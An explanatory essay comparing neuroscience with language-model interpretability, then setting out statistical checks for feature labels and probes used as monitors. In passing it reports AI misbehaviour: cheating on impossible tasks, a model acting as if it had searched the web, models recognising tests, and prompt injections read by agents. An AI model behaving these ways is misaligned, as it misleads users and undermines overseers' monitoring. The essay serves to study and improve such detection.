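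The argument about sampling is more useful for language models than the final number. Estimates of the brain's energy use suggest that neurons in the primate cortex fire about once per second on average. Many published studies report background rates well above that, apparently because electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells. Researchers who study features face a similar bias. In the experiment with artificial activations, most SAEs found mainly the common features. Tian and colleagues had to exclude features that fired too rarely before measuring sensitivity. If the features that matter for safety are rare, the well-studied ones may be a poor guide to them.

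Olshausen also questions whether some of the categories are real. Textbooks divide V1 cells into simple cells, which respond to either a light or a dark bar at a given place, and complex cells, which respond to both. He asks whether this division exists in the brain or results from testing cells with bars. Categories in a language model can also result from the researchers' method, as when they sort activations into 171 emotions because they began with 171 emotion words.

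### The case for artificial stimuli

Rust and Movshon argued in their 2005 article *In Praise of Artifice* that researchers should keep using artificial stimuli rather than switch entirely to natural ones. They agreed that a good model has to predict responses to natural scenes, but they thought researchers should build the model with artificial stimuli and use natural scenes to test it.

Rust also co-wrote the review by Carandini and colleagues, which presents both sides. The case for starting with simple input is that neurons are so nonlinear that nobody could work out a model from their responses to complicated input alone. The review's example is Hodgkin and Huxley, who discovered how a nerve cell produces an electrical impulse by holding the voltage across its membrane at fixed values, which never happens in a living animal. If they had injected currents that imitated natural input,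 they would probably not have found their equations, even with modern computers.

An argument against simple stimuli is that they only help if the researcher has guessed roughly what the cell does. Bars work for cells that respond to edges, but they may reveal nothing about a cell in a later area that responds to whole scenes. For those cells, it may be better to explore with natural images first and design simpler ones afterwards. Also, in a nonlinear system, the responses to several simple patterns shown separately don't determine the response to all of them together.

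Exhaustive testing can't settle the dispute. Olshausen points out that an image patch of 8 by 8 pixels, each with 64 possible shades of grey, can show 64⁶⁴ different images, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰. Similarly, a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹²⁵ possible prompts of 25 tokens. Researchers in both fields have to choose a tiny sample and assume that it is informative about the rest.

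Interpretability researchers already use both approaches. Auto-interpretation resembles exploration with natural images, since the explainer works from passages that people wrote for other reasons. Concept vectors and probes start from designed material. The Tylenol messages are as artificial as a grating, but because only the dose changes, they show more clearly than real conversations could whether a vector responds to the dose or to the user's fear. In real conversations, a dangerous dose usually comes with a frightened user, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

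The two camps in neuroscience disagree about where to look for a description but agree on how to test one. Carandini and colleagues list as their first point of agreement that an adequate model should predict responses to arbitrary stimuli, including those seen in nature. They add that researchers had not tested many standard models this way. By that standard, it is fine to build a concept vector from artificial stories, but the work is unfinished until somebody tests the vector on the text it is meant for.

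### One actress among a hundred pictures

In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from cells far beyond V1 in people with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, roughly a hundred in a typical session. One cell responded to very different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to the other pictures. Some other cells responded even to a person's written name. Neuroscientists came to label such cells "concept cells."

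There is strong evidence that these cells' responses don't depend on appearance. A photograph and a printed name have no shapes or colours in common, so a cell that responds to both must be responding to something more abstract. Some of Gemma's features failed an easier test of invariance, the change from Latin to Cyrillic script.

The evidence that a cell responds only to one person is much weaker, because it depends on how many other things the patient saw. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things besides the actress, and the cell responds to 50 of them, or 0.5 per cent. The chance that none of those 50 is among 99 other pictures is about

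0.995⁹⁹ ≈ 0.61.

A cell that responds to 51 different things would seem to respond only to one actress in about six out of ten sessions. With 999 other pictures, the chance of this mistake falls below 1 per cent, but a hospital patient can view only a limited number of pictures.

The choice of pictures matters as well as their number. A cell that represented the television series *Friends* would respond to Aniston and ignore the Eiffel Tower, so pictures of her co-stars would test for this far better than any number of landmarks. For the same reason, McCann's discrimination score tests a feature's label against the feature's nearest neighbours instead of random text.

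A short label is a reasonable hypothesis about a cell that responds to only one person across a hundred pictures. But it misleads readers who take it to mean that the cell responds to nothing else the patient knows.

### Selective cells and silenced song

Hu and colleagues take two further warnings from neuroscience. One comes from Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who studied the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and following rules. Some cells there respond selectively to a feature of the task. When the researchers left those cells out of the analysis, they could still decode the task from the activity of the remaining cells.

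This can happen when many cells each carry a little information. Suppose each of 400 cells separates two tasks with an AUROC of only 0.53, which is too weak for anyone to label the cell. If the cells' noise is independent, a weighted sum of all 400 reaches an AUROC of about 0.93.

The same arithmetic applies to features. An auditor who finds every feature labelled "deception" inactive has checked only the selective ones. Information about deception may still be spread across hundreds of features that have other labels or none. A probe trained on the whole activation could detect it, which is one reason to use probes alongside labelled features. However, the experiment does not show that the brain uses the scattered information. In another study of human vision, described by Hu and colleagues, researchers could decode the category of an object a person was seeing from many parts of the visual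 system, but only some of those parts predicted how the person would categorise it.

The other warning concerns interventions. Otchy and colleagues (2015) studied a brain region that zebra finches use in singing their learned song. The song broke down at once when the researchers suddenly silenced the region, but after they permanently destroyed it, the birds sang badly for a while and then recovered.

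The recovery shows that the bird doesn't need the region to sing, although the sudden silencing seems to show that it does. Hu and colleagues propose that suddenly silencing the region also upsets the regions that receive its signals. Given time, those regions can adjust to the loss.

Ablating a feature is always like suddenly silencing a brain area, because a model in use does not relearn. Developers can use the result to predict what would happen if someone suppressed that feature in the current model, which is often what they want to know. But the result doesn't show that the model needs the feature for the behaviour. To imitate a permanent brain lesion, researchers would have to remove the feature and continue training the model. If cheating on impossible tasks returned after such training, the ablated feature would have been one of several routes to cheating.

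### Where a model is easier to study

The most obvious difference is that researchers can record everything in a model. They can run it on a million passages, save the activation at every layer and token, and rerun the same passages a year later. In brains, electrodes tend to pick up the more active neurons, and researchers can test a neuron on only a limited number of pictures, so they have to guess how it responds to others. Failures are also easier to interpret in a model. A neuron may fail to respond to a picture because of noise. A model produces practically the same activations each time it is given the same text, so noise does not explain why the "mice" feature is inactive on a Serbian sentence about mice.

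However, the advantage applies more to neurons and layers than to features, because an SAE may never learn a feature for what researchers are looking for.

In a brain, too, the stimulus only partly determines the response. Olshausen cites an estimate that ongoing activity in the surrounding population can account for 80 per cent of the variation in a V1 neuron's response. The researcher controls the picture but not the brain's state when the picture is shown. In a language model, the weights and the text so far determine the activations, so a researcher who has both can recreate the model's state exactly. The researcher can then delete earlier sentences one at a time to find out which one changed a feature's response.

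Interventions are also more exact in language models than in brains. A drug injected into the cortex spreads through thousands of cells, whereas a researcher can change one direction at one token in a model and leave everything else as it was. However, even an exact change can put the model in a state that no text would produce, and researchers don't always know what the numbers they changed meant.

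Brains also change while researchers study them. Neurons can respond differently to the same thing from one day to the next, which neuroscientists call representational drift. A neuron's label may therefore become inaccurate even if the animal's surroundings stay the same. In ordinary use a model's weights are fixed, so a feature will respond to a given text the same way next month as it does today. If a label works in testing and later fails, the first thing to examine is how the new text differs from the test prompts.

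A feature's response to a given sentence can change even though the model's weights are fixed. Some cells in the retina adapt to recent input, becoming more sensitive to horizontal patterns after long exposure to vertical ones. Preceding text can have a comparable effect in a language model, because the model processes each sentence in the context of everything before it. A feature tested on a paragraph by itself could respond differently to the same paragraph after 100,000 tokens of conversation.

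Every copy of a model also has the same weights, so a test of a label on one copy applies to all others that receive the same text, whereas a brain cell that responds to a particular actress in one patient has no exact counterpart in another.

### Where a model is harder to study

That advantage lasts only until the developer releases a new version. A brain drifts gradually, so a researcher who records every day has a chance to notice and adjust, but a company can replace a model overnight. If the new model has a different number of layers or longer activations, researchers cannot copy the old vector across. If it has the same shape, the old vector will still produce a number for every token, which may be worse because the number looks as trustworthy as before. Anthropic's comparison of snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that training can greatly change how active a feature is on some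 kinds of text while leaving it almost the same on others, so a quick check on ordinary documents could miss the change.

Models and brains also keep track of the past in different ways. Nuo Li and colleagues (2016), whose experiment Hu and colleagues describe, studied mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity on both sides of a motor area predicted what the mouse would do. When the team briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. The plan seems to have survived the silencing of one side because the other side maintained it.

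A transformer doesn't have to keep activity going in this way, because attention can bring in information from an earlier token when it becomes relevant, even if no feature has represented it in the meantime. The emotion vectors, for example, mostly follow the current text. A model may therefore have no relevant feature active for 10,000 tokens and then act on an insult from the start of the conversation, so a monitor that takes occasional readings could miss the insult's influence.

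This difference also affects interventions, because suppressing a feature at one token leaves the activations of earlier tokens unchanged, and the model can still use them. Researchers who change only the last token might therefore see no effect and wrongly conclude that the feature is unimportant. On the other hand, they can save all the earlier activations and search them for what the model used, which nobody can do with the past activity of a brain.

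The hardest part of the comparison is the word "natural". For an animal, natural scenes are the input that its evolution and experience have prepared it for. In *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes*, Pecka, Han and colleagues (2014) found that V1 neurons need normal visual experience after the eyes open to become sensitive to the wider structure of natural scenes. An animal's eye movements also affect what reaches its retina. In *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision*, a study of cat V1, natural scenes presented with simulated eye movements produced sparse and highly reproducible responses.

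Neuroscientists therefore have a reason to expect that natural scenes will show them what a neuron is for. That reason applies much less to language models in open-ended use. The closest thing a language model has to natural scenes is the text it was trained on. A conversation with a user may be close to that text, but half a million tokens of program logs may be as unusual for the model as drifting stripes on a screen are for a monkey. Developers reduce the gap by training models on conversations and long tasks, but people find new uses for models much faster than a monkey's visual world changes.

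Natural images are a reasonable standard for testing V1 neurons because the same kind of image shaped those neurons and will keep reaching them. A language model's training text can differ from what its users send, so researchers who test a label on "natural input" need to specify which of the two they mean. A label that holds on a large sample of training text has been tested against what the model learned, but it may not hold on what users send.

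An animal's goals can also change what its neurons respond to. Carandini and colleagues report that attention during a visual search changed how strongly monkeys' V4 neurons fired and which angles and stripe widths they responded to most. A label for one of those neurons would need to mention what the monkey was looking for. Instructions play a similar role for a language model, and researchers can vary them far more easily than a monkey's task. But a model may also infer unstated goals, for example when it treats a prompt as a possible test, and researchers can't identify those goals simply by reading the prompt.

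### Measuring brains and image networks in the same way

So far the comparison has been an analogy, but in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared the two directly by applying the same measure of interpretability to an image network and to brain recordings.

| System | What they analysed | Images |
|---|---|---|
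| ResNet50, an image network | 256 neurons in one layer | CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures |
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects | 449 recording sites | 447 faces and 932 other objects |
| A face area in the macaque brain | 159 neurons | 2,100 human and monkey faces |
| Human brains | fMRI scans of eight people | 9,000 to 10,000 natural images per person |

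For each neuron, Klindt and colleagues found the five images that activated it most and used software to measure how alike those images were. The score is essentially the average similarity over all pairs of the five images. They then grouped images that produced similar patterns of activity across all the neurons, and treated each group as defining a direction. In the image network and in all three sets of brain data, these directions were more interpretable than single neurons. They suggest that the brain may also use superposition, representing more features than it has neurons.

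In another test, software was given a unit's nine most activating images and had to choose which of two further images also activated it strongly. The researchers then made the task harder by drawing the images from the middle of the unit's activation range. Accuracy fell, as expected, but it was still higher for the directions than for the single units.

The evidence for superposition is weaker than it may appear. The method groups images by the activity they produce, and similar-looking images tend to produce similar activity, so a group is likely to look coherent whatever the network has learned. Random directions in BERT seemed meaningful for much the same reason. Klindt and colleagues found that the groups were more interpretable than single neurons in untrained image networks too. The software's judgements also agreed well with people's only for the network's early layers, with an AUROC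 of up to 0.71, whereas two of the macaque datasets come from areas that process objects and faces.

Klindt and colleagues also used the brain scans to test whether directions stay stable over time. They compared two consecutive sessions, using 88 images that a person had seen in both, and found that activity along the directions matched better than activity in individual voxels (the small cubes of brain tissue that a scanner measures). The directions also carried over better from one person to another. Some apparent drift in single units may therefore leave the larger pattern intact, just as SAE features can vary between training runs while the space they span stays similar. But two consecutive sessions provide little evidence about change over months, and a voxel is not a single unit, because it contains many neurons. The images were also of the same general kind throughout, so the result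 shows that directions hold across people and sessions but doesn't test whether they hold for other kinds of stimulus.

### Are category labels alike in brains and models?

Image networks and brains both contain units that respond selectively to categories such as faces. Work on the macaque recordings suggests caution about treating this as evidence that they represent categories in the same way, and even about what the selectivity shows in the brain. Vinken and colleagues, who collected the data using faces and other objects, concluded that the images a cell responds to most strongly give an incomplete picture of the cell. They thought that "face cells" are better understood as part of a general system for representing objects. If these cells also carry information about keyboards and round objects, the label "face" describes only their strongest responses, as "overdue payments" did for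 the invented feature 4,117.

The result of comparing a model with a brain could also depend on whether researchers match single neurons or directions, which combine several neurons. Higgins and colleagues (2021) recorded 159 neurons in the macaque face area and reported that single neurons represented separate, interpretable properties of faces. Klindt and colleagues analysed the same recordings and found that directions matched such properties better. Both findings can be true, since some single neurons may match a property well even if directions do better on average.

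In both artificial networks and brains, how selectively a unit responds to a category can differ from how much the network uses that unit. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that, in image networks, a unit's selectivity for a category is a poor guide to how much the network relies on it. In other experiments, changing some interpretable units did affect the output. In primates, interventions on face-selective areas have affected the perception of faces, so those areas do contribute to it, but this doesn't show what they compute. Researchers therefore face similar problems in both cases. That similarity does not establish that a face unit in a network and a face cell in a monkey respond to the same images, or that the label for either would still hold on new kinds of images.

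The comparison with brains is weaker for language models than for image models. Researchers can show the same photograph to an image network and a monkey and compare their responses. They can't do this for a "deception" feature, because monkeys can't read the conversation in which it becomes active. People can, but reading about deception is different from deceiving someone, and a brain scan taken during reading would not show which of the two the feature represents.

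## How can a label be checked for the use it is meant for?

Neuroscientists test a description of a V1 cell on natural scenes because those are what the animal normally sees. The equivalent test for a label uses text from the setting where somebody plans to rely on it. As an invented example, suppose a company wants to use an SAE feature labelled "threat" to find messages in which customers threaten its support staff. The label came from passages of news and fiction. To check it for this use, the company could take these steps:

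1. Write down the claim and its range of use.
2. Write down which results would count against it.
3. Draw messages at random from traffic like that of the intended use.
4. Have people who do not see the activations decide whether each message contains a threat.
5. Measure precision at several levels of activation, including weak ones.
6. Measure recall on threats that somebody found without using the feature.
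7. Repeat the measurements by language, length and task.
8. Repeat them after each update of the model.

### Writing down the claim

Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist for the first step. They ask researchers, among other things, to name the quantity they measure, list the alternatives they have not ruled out, and complete the line "This applies to: (and not beyond)". The company might write, "When this feature is active on a customer's message in an English or Spanish support chat, the customer is threatening a person." The company also has to say whether a threat to sue or to cancel a subscription counts, so that two readers can agree on whether a message is a threat without looking at the feature.

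Anyone who claims that a label works should state what counts as one case, such as a message or a whole conversation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that probes are usually scored on single rows of data, while the burden of false alarms depends on how many tasks or conversations they affect. If a feature wrongly fires on 5 per cent of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will fire at least once in about 40 per cent of harmless ten-message conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the errors are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent.

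For the second step, the company needs a minimum precision and at least one rival label, such as "anger". It could test the rival with pairs of angry messages on the same subject and of similar length, where only one message in each pair contains a threat. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) shows why such pairs matter. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read. On a standard test in familiar applications, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, but a classifier that used only seven numbers about lengths and positions in the conversation, and nothing from inside the model, reached 0.96 to 0.98. When each attack was compared with a copy that lacked only the injected text, and position no longer revealed the attack, the classifier scored 0.65 to 0.75 and the probes had a median of 0.87. The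 probes had therefore learned something about injections, but the standard test could not have shown this.

Writing predictions down in advance also lets outsiders see what changed later. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, publicly registered forecasts of how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in use. After seeing the outcomes, they found they had entered one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, an error that favoured their method. Once they corrected it, their forecasts no longer scored better on average than the assumption that every rate would stay the same.

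### Judges who do not see the activations

A judge who knows that the feature fired on a message will tend to look for a threat in it. Judges should therefore see only the message, its context and the written definition. The company can add some messages with obvious threats and some with none to check whether the judges apply the definition. Tian and colleagues used controls of this kind. Their annotators rated 96 per cent of the passages that had activated a feature as closely related to it or indistinguishable from its other passages, and gave none of the texts written for other features either rating.

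Reading a suggested label before the passage can also bias a judge. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one of the three experts read the labels first and later overrode three of their own diagnoses, which the researchers attribute to anchoring. The two who read the passages first did not show this bias. Agreement between pairs of experts was only moderate to substantial (a kappa of 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so it is worth having at least two people judge the difficult messages.

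A language model can do the first search for threatening messages, but a person has to confirm the ones it finds. When threats are rare, most of the messages it flags may be false alarms, and recall calculated from them would be based mostly on harmless messages.

### Precision, from the strongest activations to the weakest

Suppose judges examine 300 messages on which the feature was active and find a threat in every one. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *e* is 0.99 per cent, so the company can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. When judges find no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of messages.

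That limit applies only to the kind of activation the judges examined. Kim and colleagues took five passages from each of four levels of strength, which is better than taking 20 of the strongest. But even if the label is correct for all five passages at one level, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 45 per cent at that level. The company could instead sort all the feature's activations by strength, divide them into quarters and judge 300 from each. The results might look like this.

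| Activations | Messages with a threat, out of 300 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest quarter | 300 | 100% |
| Second quarter | 282 | 94% |
| Third quarter | 210 | 70% |
| Weakest quarter | 96 | 32% |
| All | 888 of 1,200 | 74% |

If the company raised an alarm only for the strongest quarter of the feature's activations, it would miss 588 of the 888 threats in the sample, or about two-thirds of those the feature can find. Raising an alarm for the top half gives a precision of 97 per cent and catches about two-thirds of these threats.

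The calculation assumes that the 300 messages are independent. If 40 of them came from one furious customer, the company would learn much less from them than from 40 messages from different people.

### Setting an alarm threshold

Setting a threshold also requires enough independent cases. In the simplest method, the company scores *m* harmless conversations and sets the threshold at the highest score. The chance that more than 5 per cent of all harmless conversations score above this threshold is at most 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5 per cent at *m* = 59. To keep the chance that more than 1 per cent score above it below 5 per cent, the company needs 299 conversations. These numbers don't measure how many real threats would still score high enough to raise an alarm.

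Gao applied this reasoning to probes in four settings. In one, the probes predicted whether an agent would carry out an injected instruction, and each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but with its threshold set to allow false alarms on at most 5 per cent of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. A second probe, set to allow at most 10 per cent, raised false alarms on 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7 per cent. If the cases used to set the threshold had been like the test cases, a false alarm rate at least this high would have had a probability of about 0.2 per cent, so the two groups probably differed.

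Another setting had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to set a threshold even for a 10 per cent limit on false alarms, so Gao set none. All four settings are benchmarks, and the 38 cases fell short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. These results are better evidence that a detector with a high AUROC can be useless as an alarm than of how often this happens. Good results on small tests also call for caution, since a detector that raises no false alarms in 75 cases could still have a true rate of 4.8 per cent.

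### Recall on cases found another way

To measure recall, the company needs threats that somebody found without the feature. The most straightforward way is to judge random messages. If one in 1,000 contains a threat, 10,000 messages will contain about ten. Suppose the feature was active on eight of those. Wilson's interval, a standard formula for a proportion *p* in a small sample of *n*, gives

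(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 10, recall could be anywhere from 49 to 94 per cent. After 10,000 judgements, the company still would not know whether the feature misses half of all threats or one in 17.

To estimate a recall near 80 per cent to within a margin *d*, it needs about 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / *d*² cases.

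| Margin | Threats needed | Random messages to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 16 | 16,000 |
| 10 points | 62 | 62,000 |
| 5 points | 246 | 246,000 |

At one minute per message, the last row would take 4,100 hours.

Stratified sampling can reduce the number of messages the company has to judge. The company first divides its messages with an inexpensive screen, such as a language model that reads the text, and then judges a larger share of the group in which threats are more common. Suppose a million messages contain 1,000 threats, and the screen flags 20,000 messages that include 900 of them. Judging about 5,470 flagged messages should turn up 246 threats. If the feature was active on 209 of these, its estimated recall on flagged threats is 85 per cent.

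The remaining 980,000 messages still contain 100 threats, so the company also judges 10,000 of those. It then weights each group by its size:

recall = Σₕ *N*ₕ*a*ₕ / Σₕ *N*ₕ*c*ₕ.

Here *N*ₕ is the number of messages in group *h*, *c*ₕ is the share of judged messages that contain a threat, and *a*ₕ is the share that both contain a threat and activate the feature. Each judged message represents about 3.7 messages in the flagged group and 98 in the unflagged group. The result depends heavily on chance, since the 10,000 unflagged messages will contain only about one threat.

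| Threats among the 10,000 unflagged messages | Estimated recall |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| One, and the feature was active | 86% |
| One, and the feature was inactive | 77% |

More than a third of the time, the company would find no threats in its sample of unflagged messages. Even when it found none, up to about three in 10,000 unflagged messages could contain a threat, or nearly 300 in all. If the feature missed all of them, its true recall would be only 64 per cent. Stratified sampling has reduced the work from 246,000 judgements to about 15,500, but the company now depends on the screen having missed few threats.

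The bias is worst when the screen and the feature miss the same cases. If both respond mainly to violent English words, both will miss a polite threat or one in Spanish, and recall will look higher than it is. Using the feature itself as the screen would put every threat it misses into the group that the company hardly examines. Using two or three screens that work differently, such as complaints from staff, a keyword search and a language model, makes it less likely that they will all miss the same threats as the feature.

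### Languages, lengths, tasks and updates

Testing every combination of language, length and task quickly becomes a lot of work. Three languages, three lengths and four tasks make 36 combinations, so judging 300 activations for each would take 10,800 judgments. A balanced sample of 1,200 is a reasonable start, because each message counts towards one language, one length and one task. It gives the company 300 messages per task and 400 for each language and each length. It would not reveal a failure confined to one combination, such as long technical conversations in Spanish.

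Checking ten groups also makes it more likely that at least one limit is wrong by chance. To be 95 per cent confident that all ten limits hold, the company can use a 99.5 per cent limit for each group. It then needs 528 error-free messages from a group, instead of about 300, to conclude that the group's error rate is below 1 per cent.

After a model update, the company can keep its judgements about which customer messages contain a threat, because those don't depend on the model. It only has to recompute the activations. For a feature that monitors the model's own replies, it also needs new judgements, since the new model will write different replies.

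Traffic can change even when the model does not. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may explain part of this. It therefore makes sense to add recent messages regularly.

### Where realistic text comes from

Researchers outside the large developers mostly rely on two public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat comes from people who received free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), LMSYS-Chat-1M has shorter conversations and more edge cases and badly defined tasks, while WildChat is closer to what people need in daily life.

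WildChat has about a million conversations and over 2.5 million turns (*SPARD*, 2026), but they date from 2023 and 2024, and the replies are from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A researcher who runs a current model on them is measuring how that model processes another model's answers. Many of the conversations are also near-duplicates. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 conversations, and only 384,336 conversations remained after near-duplicates were removed. A random sample of 300 from the full collection could include about 24 conversations that use that template, which should not be counted as independent cases.

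Developers have more recent text in their private logs. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from which software had removed identifying details. Even this sample excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A label that passes a check on such logs has therefore not been tested on the kinds of text they exclude, such as a company's contracts.

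The team used the logs to simulate a release. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, had the new model write the next reply and used a language model to grade it. Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came more from differences between the simulation software and the real product than from changes in what users asked.

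Simulated conversations also looked much less like tests than ordinary evaluations do, which matters for models that recognise tests. When the team started from WildChat, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent logs, so outsiders can learn something from old public text. The study graded behaviour and did not examine features or probes, but a developer could record activations during the same simulation.

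Tools make simulation harder because their results depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools used in internal coding sessions. When that model had the original code and other aids, a second model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without the aids, the rate was 11.6 per cent. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes simulations for customer-service agents, replaces any tool that could change something with invented responses. Its simulations therefore don't test delays, lasting changes or side effects in the real systems, or any feature that would respond to them.

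Very rare cases may be missing from all of these sources. An event that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Some recent studies have run features or probes on real text. Sofroniew and colleagues read the chat passages that most activated their emotion vectors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their verbalizer to shared conversations, and Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms on user traffic. None of the three estimated recall on cases that people had found in the same text by other means. That step is the most expensive part of the procedure and has the least published evidence.

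Another way to test labels is to search with them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used SAE features to find texts that match a description. In a search for prompts that mix languages, the best-matching feature had a label about multi-language conversations and scored 0.810, while the comparison method scored 0.235. But in another search, a feature labelled "The user is requesting creative generation or writing from the assistant" scored 0.110, while the comparison method scored 0.719, and a reader could not have told from the wording of the two labels which one to trust.

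### When a label fails

Kim and colleagues suggest a remedy for each problem they diagnose, such as rewriting a label that missed the pattern or retraining an SAE that split a concept arbitrarily. They did not test these remedies. For the "threat" feature, the right response depends on where the errors are.

| What the check finds | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| The label holds in English but not in Spanish, or only for strong activations | Narrow it to "threat, in English, when strongly active" |
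| Weak activations are mostly threats to cancel a subscription | Split it into two labels, with a stated activation level that separates them |
| The label is precise, but the feature misses many threats | Keep the label for what it detects, and train a new detector on examples that include the missed threats |
| The feature responds equally to angry messages with and without threats | Withdraw the claim that it represents threats |

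The company needs a new sample to test a narrower label, because it chose that label to fit the old sample. Suppose the true precision is 90 per cent in each of 20 groups, and judges look at 20 activations per group. Each group has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, chance of showing no errors, so two or three groups will probably look perfect by luck. If the company restricts the label to those groups, it will report a precision of 100 per cent when the true figure is still 90 per cent.

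A new detector likewise needs test messages that played no part in its training. In one benchmark that Gao used, however, 207 of the 969 requests in the official test set also appeared in the training set. The probe did about as well on the other 762, but finding that out required separating them from the duplicates.

A feature can still be useful after the company withdraws its claim about what the feature means. If the feature reliably picks out angry messages, the company can relabel it "anger" and check that label in the same way. The company can also use the feature to decide which messages staff read first, as long as nobody takes an inactive feature as a sign that a conversation contains no threat.
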